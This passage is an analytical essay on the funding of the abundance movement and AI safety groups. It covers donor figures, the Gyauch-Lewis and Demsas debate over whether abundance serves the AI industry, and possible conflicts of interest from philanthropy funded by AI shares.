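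Nobody seems to know how much funding the abundance movement receives in total. The American Prospect's *New Documents Detail Nine-Figure, Silicon Valley–Funded Abundance Movement* (2026) described a leaked appeal to donors by Zack Rosen, who founded the housing group California YIMBY and the Abundance Network. Rosen claimed three billionaires had committed $260 million a year to the movement: $120 million from Arnold, $100 million from the former Microsoft chief Steve Ballmer and $40 million from Moskovitz. When a reporter asked, Rosen said that the figure was an estimate, that Arnold's share was wrong, and that actual grants were probably closer to $40 million.

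Rosen's lower estimate of what abundance groups receive in a year may be too low. Coefficient Giving's fund and the Recoding America Fund, which has $120 million to spend over six years on making government work better, would alone come to about $60 million a year if both spent evenly. Abundance funding is still modest by the standards of American politics. In Breakthrough Journal, Alex Trembath compared it with estimates of about $3 billion for the democracy movement, $7 billion for the women's movement and $9 billion for the climate movement. Super PACs concerned with AI spent more on the 2026 elections than Rosen thinks abundance groups receive in a year.

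### Does abundance serve the AI industry?

Dylan Gyauch-Lewis of the Revolving Door Project, a group that investigates corporate influence on government, made the case against the abundance movement in The New Republic in February 2026. The group had published a report on the movement's donors in September 2025. In the press release, *Who is Behind the Growing Abundance Movement?* (2025), the group's director, Jeff Hauser, said that rich people and groups with an interest in deregulation were attaching their old agenda to a fashionable idea. The AI Now Institute made a narrower charge about energy for data centres.

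Gyauch-Lewis begins with the donors and sponsors but also attacks the movement's main argument. Companies have been building data centres quickly despite the veto points, and residents who delay one often use the procedures that abundance writers want to limit. In Memphis, more than a dozen local officials signed non-disclosure agreements about Elon Musk's xAI site, and some city council members knew nothing about it. Gyauch-Lewis takes this as an example of what happens without the "bottlenecks".

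Jerusalem Demsas replied within days in The Argument's *Stop calling housing regulations “small-bore”*. She wrote that data centre developers were having little trouble and didn't need a movement like the YIMBYs to help them, and that the bills core abundance groups were working on had nothing to do with data centres. But she spent most of the article arguing that the suspicion really came from critics' inability to believe that anyone sincerely cares about dull housing rules.

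Demsas tried to show why someone would care about zoning and permitting without being paid to. She described a new study by the economists Evan Soltas and Jonathan Gruber, who compared the prices of vacant plots in Los Angeles County with and without building permits. A permit raised the price by 50 per cent on average, so a $1 million plot would be worth $1.5 million with one. They attributed a third of the gap between the cost of building a home and its sale price to permitting. Demsas also wrote that she had grown up in homes that exist because of zoning reforms, and that nobody had paid or tricked her into caring about them.

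On 11 March, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) replied in *An Argument with The Argument*, accepting that many people sincerely want more housing and agreeing with much of the housing policy. But Inclusive Abundance, which coordinates the movement, had named AI as one of its five core policy areas and left out public transport. Gyauch-Lewis also noted that no other industry gives abundance groups nearly as much as the technology industry does, and doubted that this was because the industry is uniquely generous. Gyauch-Lewis wanted the movement to stop giving Nvidia and the Trump administration a stage, and to explain how opposing a data centre differs from opposing flats.

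In *Don't make abundance the moderate omnicause* (2025), Demsas had already warned against letting the movement grow too broad. Gyauch-Lewis replied that it was too late, because the book itself covers energy, medicine and technology. Gyauch-Lewis is right about the book's scope, which Klein never hid. He said in an interview quoted by the Revolving Door Project that one aim of the book was to repair the relationship between liberals and technology.

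Gyauch-Lewis makes the stronger case on the facts about institutions. Demsas's two counterarguments depend on who counts as a core group, and the first is weaker now because voters and governors restricted data centres in many places later that year. But Demsas is right about housing. If permits add 50 per cent to the price of land, that is true regardless of who funds the campaign against them. Technology founders may also have a more ordinary reason to fund it, because a company in San Francisco has to pay its staff enough to live there.

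The charge also doesn't cover catastrophic risk, because most of Gyauch-Lewis's evidence concerns data centres, pollution and general enthusiasm for technology. A person can want quick permits for a data centre and strict tests for the models trained in it. Not everyone in the movement wanted to take up AI, either. Marshall Kosloff, who hosted the 2025 conference, recalled saying "We want nothing to do with that" when asked about the abundance position on AI.

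### Does safety money buy support for regulation?

Some people on the right make the opposite accusation. The Washington Examiner's *The data center doomers must be defeated* (2026) blames opposition to data centres on "socialist Democrats and foreign billionaires". That explanation fits badly with how widespread the opposition is, and people have their own reasons to object, such as noise and higher electricity bills.

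The funding argument is stronger when applied to AI safety itself. Open Philanthropy has paid for research, university groups and training programmes. It also funded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid for AI specialists to work in congressional offices and federal agencies. A senator who has a free expert on catastrophic risk, but none on discrimination by hiring software, will probably hear more about catastrophe. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, which helps pay for campaigns for AI regulation.

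These are real conflicts of interest, much like Arnold's seat on Meta's board. But a grant to someone who favours regulation is no stronger evidence that their opinion was bought than a grant to someone who opposes it. To show that money changed a position, a critic would need to find a recipient who changed their view after a grant, or who dropped a subject because a donor disliked it. Neither Gyauch-Lewis nor the Examiner gives such an example.

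The order of events also counts against both accusations. Yudkowsky was warning about AI in the 2000s, when hardly anyone would pay for such work. Cowen and Collison called for a science of progress more than three years before ChatGPT made AI companies a major political force. Koopman worked on technology policy for years before he started an institute for it.

### Do donors change minds or choose allies?

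If donors bought opinions, recipients would seldom oppose them, yet several do:

- Crawford accepted money from Open Philanthropy but has publicly criticised effective altruists' proposals for regulating AI.
- The Argument has money from Arnold, Collison, Emergent Ventures and Open Philanthropy. It publishes Kelsey Piper, and Gyauch-Lewis praised several of its articles that criticise the industry.
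- Rosen told donors that Mark Zuckerberg, Moskovitz, Collison and another technology founder, Ken Duda, supplied over 80 per cent of California YIMBY's money. He also wrote that the Abundance Network had built its San Francisco operation with Scott Wiener's political team. Wiener wrote SB 1047, which Zuckerberg's company, Meta, opposed.

In Wiener's case, the founders were paying for housing reform, and there is little sign that they expected a say over AI bills. Gyauch-Lewis's argument requires that money given for one cause bring influence over another, and this case suggests that it doesn't. The Argument may be better evidence, because its donors were paying for journalism on politics in general.

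Donors and recipients seem to agree most closely when the money is specifically for AI policy. Chilson made technology grants for a libertarian network before he ran AI policy at a libertarian think tank, so he did not need persuading. Effective altruists hire AI safety researchers who already think the work matters. In these cases funding predicts position, mainly because donors look for people who agree with them.

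That can still have a large effect on politics. Suppose twenty people want to start think tanks, ten who favour AI safety rules and ten who oppose them. Donors fund eight of the opponents and two of the supporters. Nobody has changed their mind, but a congressional aide who consults every think tank will hear from four opponents for each supporter. Donors can also influence which subjects an organisation has the staff to study, even if they never interfere with its conclusions.

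Money explains much less about the individual writers, whose expectations of AI are a better guide to their positions. Klein works for *The New York Times*, and Yglesias lives mainly on subscriptions to his newsletter. Both took AI risk seriously without a grant that required it, and Yglesias did so while owning shares in Nvidia.

### What if AI shares pay for the next think tanks?

The two movements may soon have far more money. Trembath cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that share sales by Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX could produce as much as $100 billion for philanthropy. He calls this almost a 20 per cent increase in American charitable giving, which would be true only if the donors gave it all away in one year. If they put it into foundations that spend 5 per cent a year, roughly the legal minimum, it would add about $5 billion annually. Even a twentieth of that would give abundance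 groups $250 million a year, six times Rosen's estimate of current grants.

Trembath, who admits he has an interest in the matter, thinks the movement will find it harder to spend such sums well than to raise them. He accepts that its goals often match the interests of investors, and does not think it needs to apologise for this. He expects rich donors to pay directly for science as well as for think tanks. In the summer of 2026 Stripe announced a $500 million project to eliminate respiratory infections, a cause the two movements share.

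Donors who made their money from AI could bring the two movements closer together, since many of Anthropic's early employees came from effective altruism and may give to both. They could also create a conflict of interest larger than any that Gyauch-Lewis describes. If a government ordered a pause that halved the price of AI shares, a foundation holding $1 billion of them would lose $500 million that it could have given away. A think tank or AI safety group that depends on the foundation would have a reason to oppose the pause.
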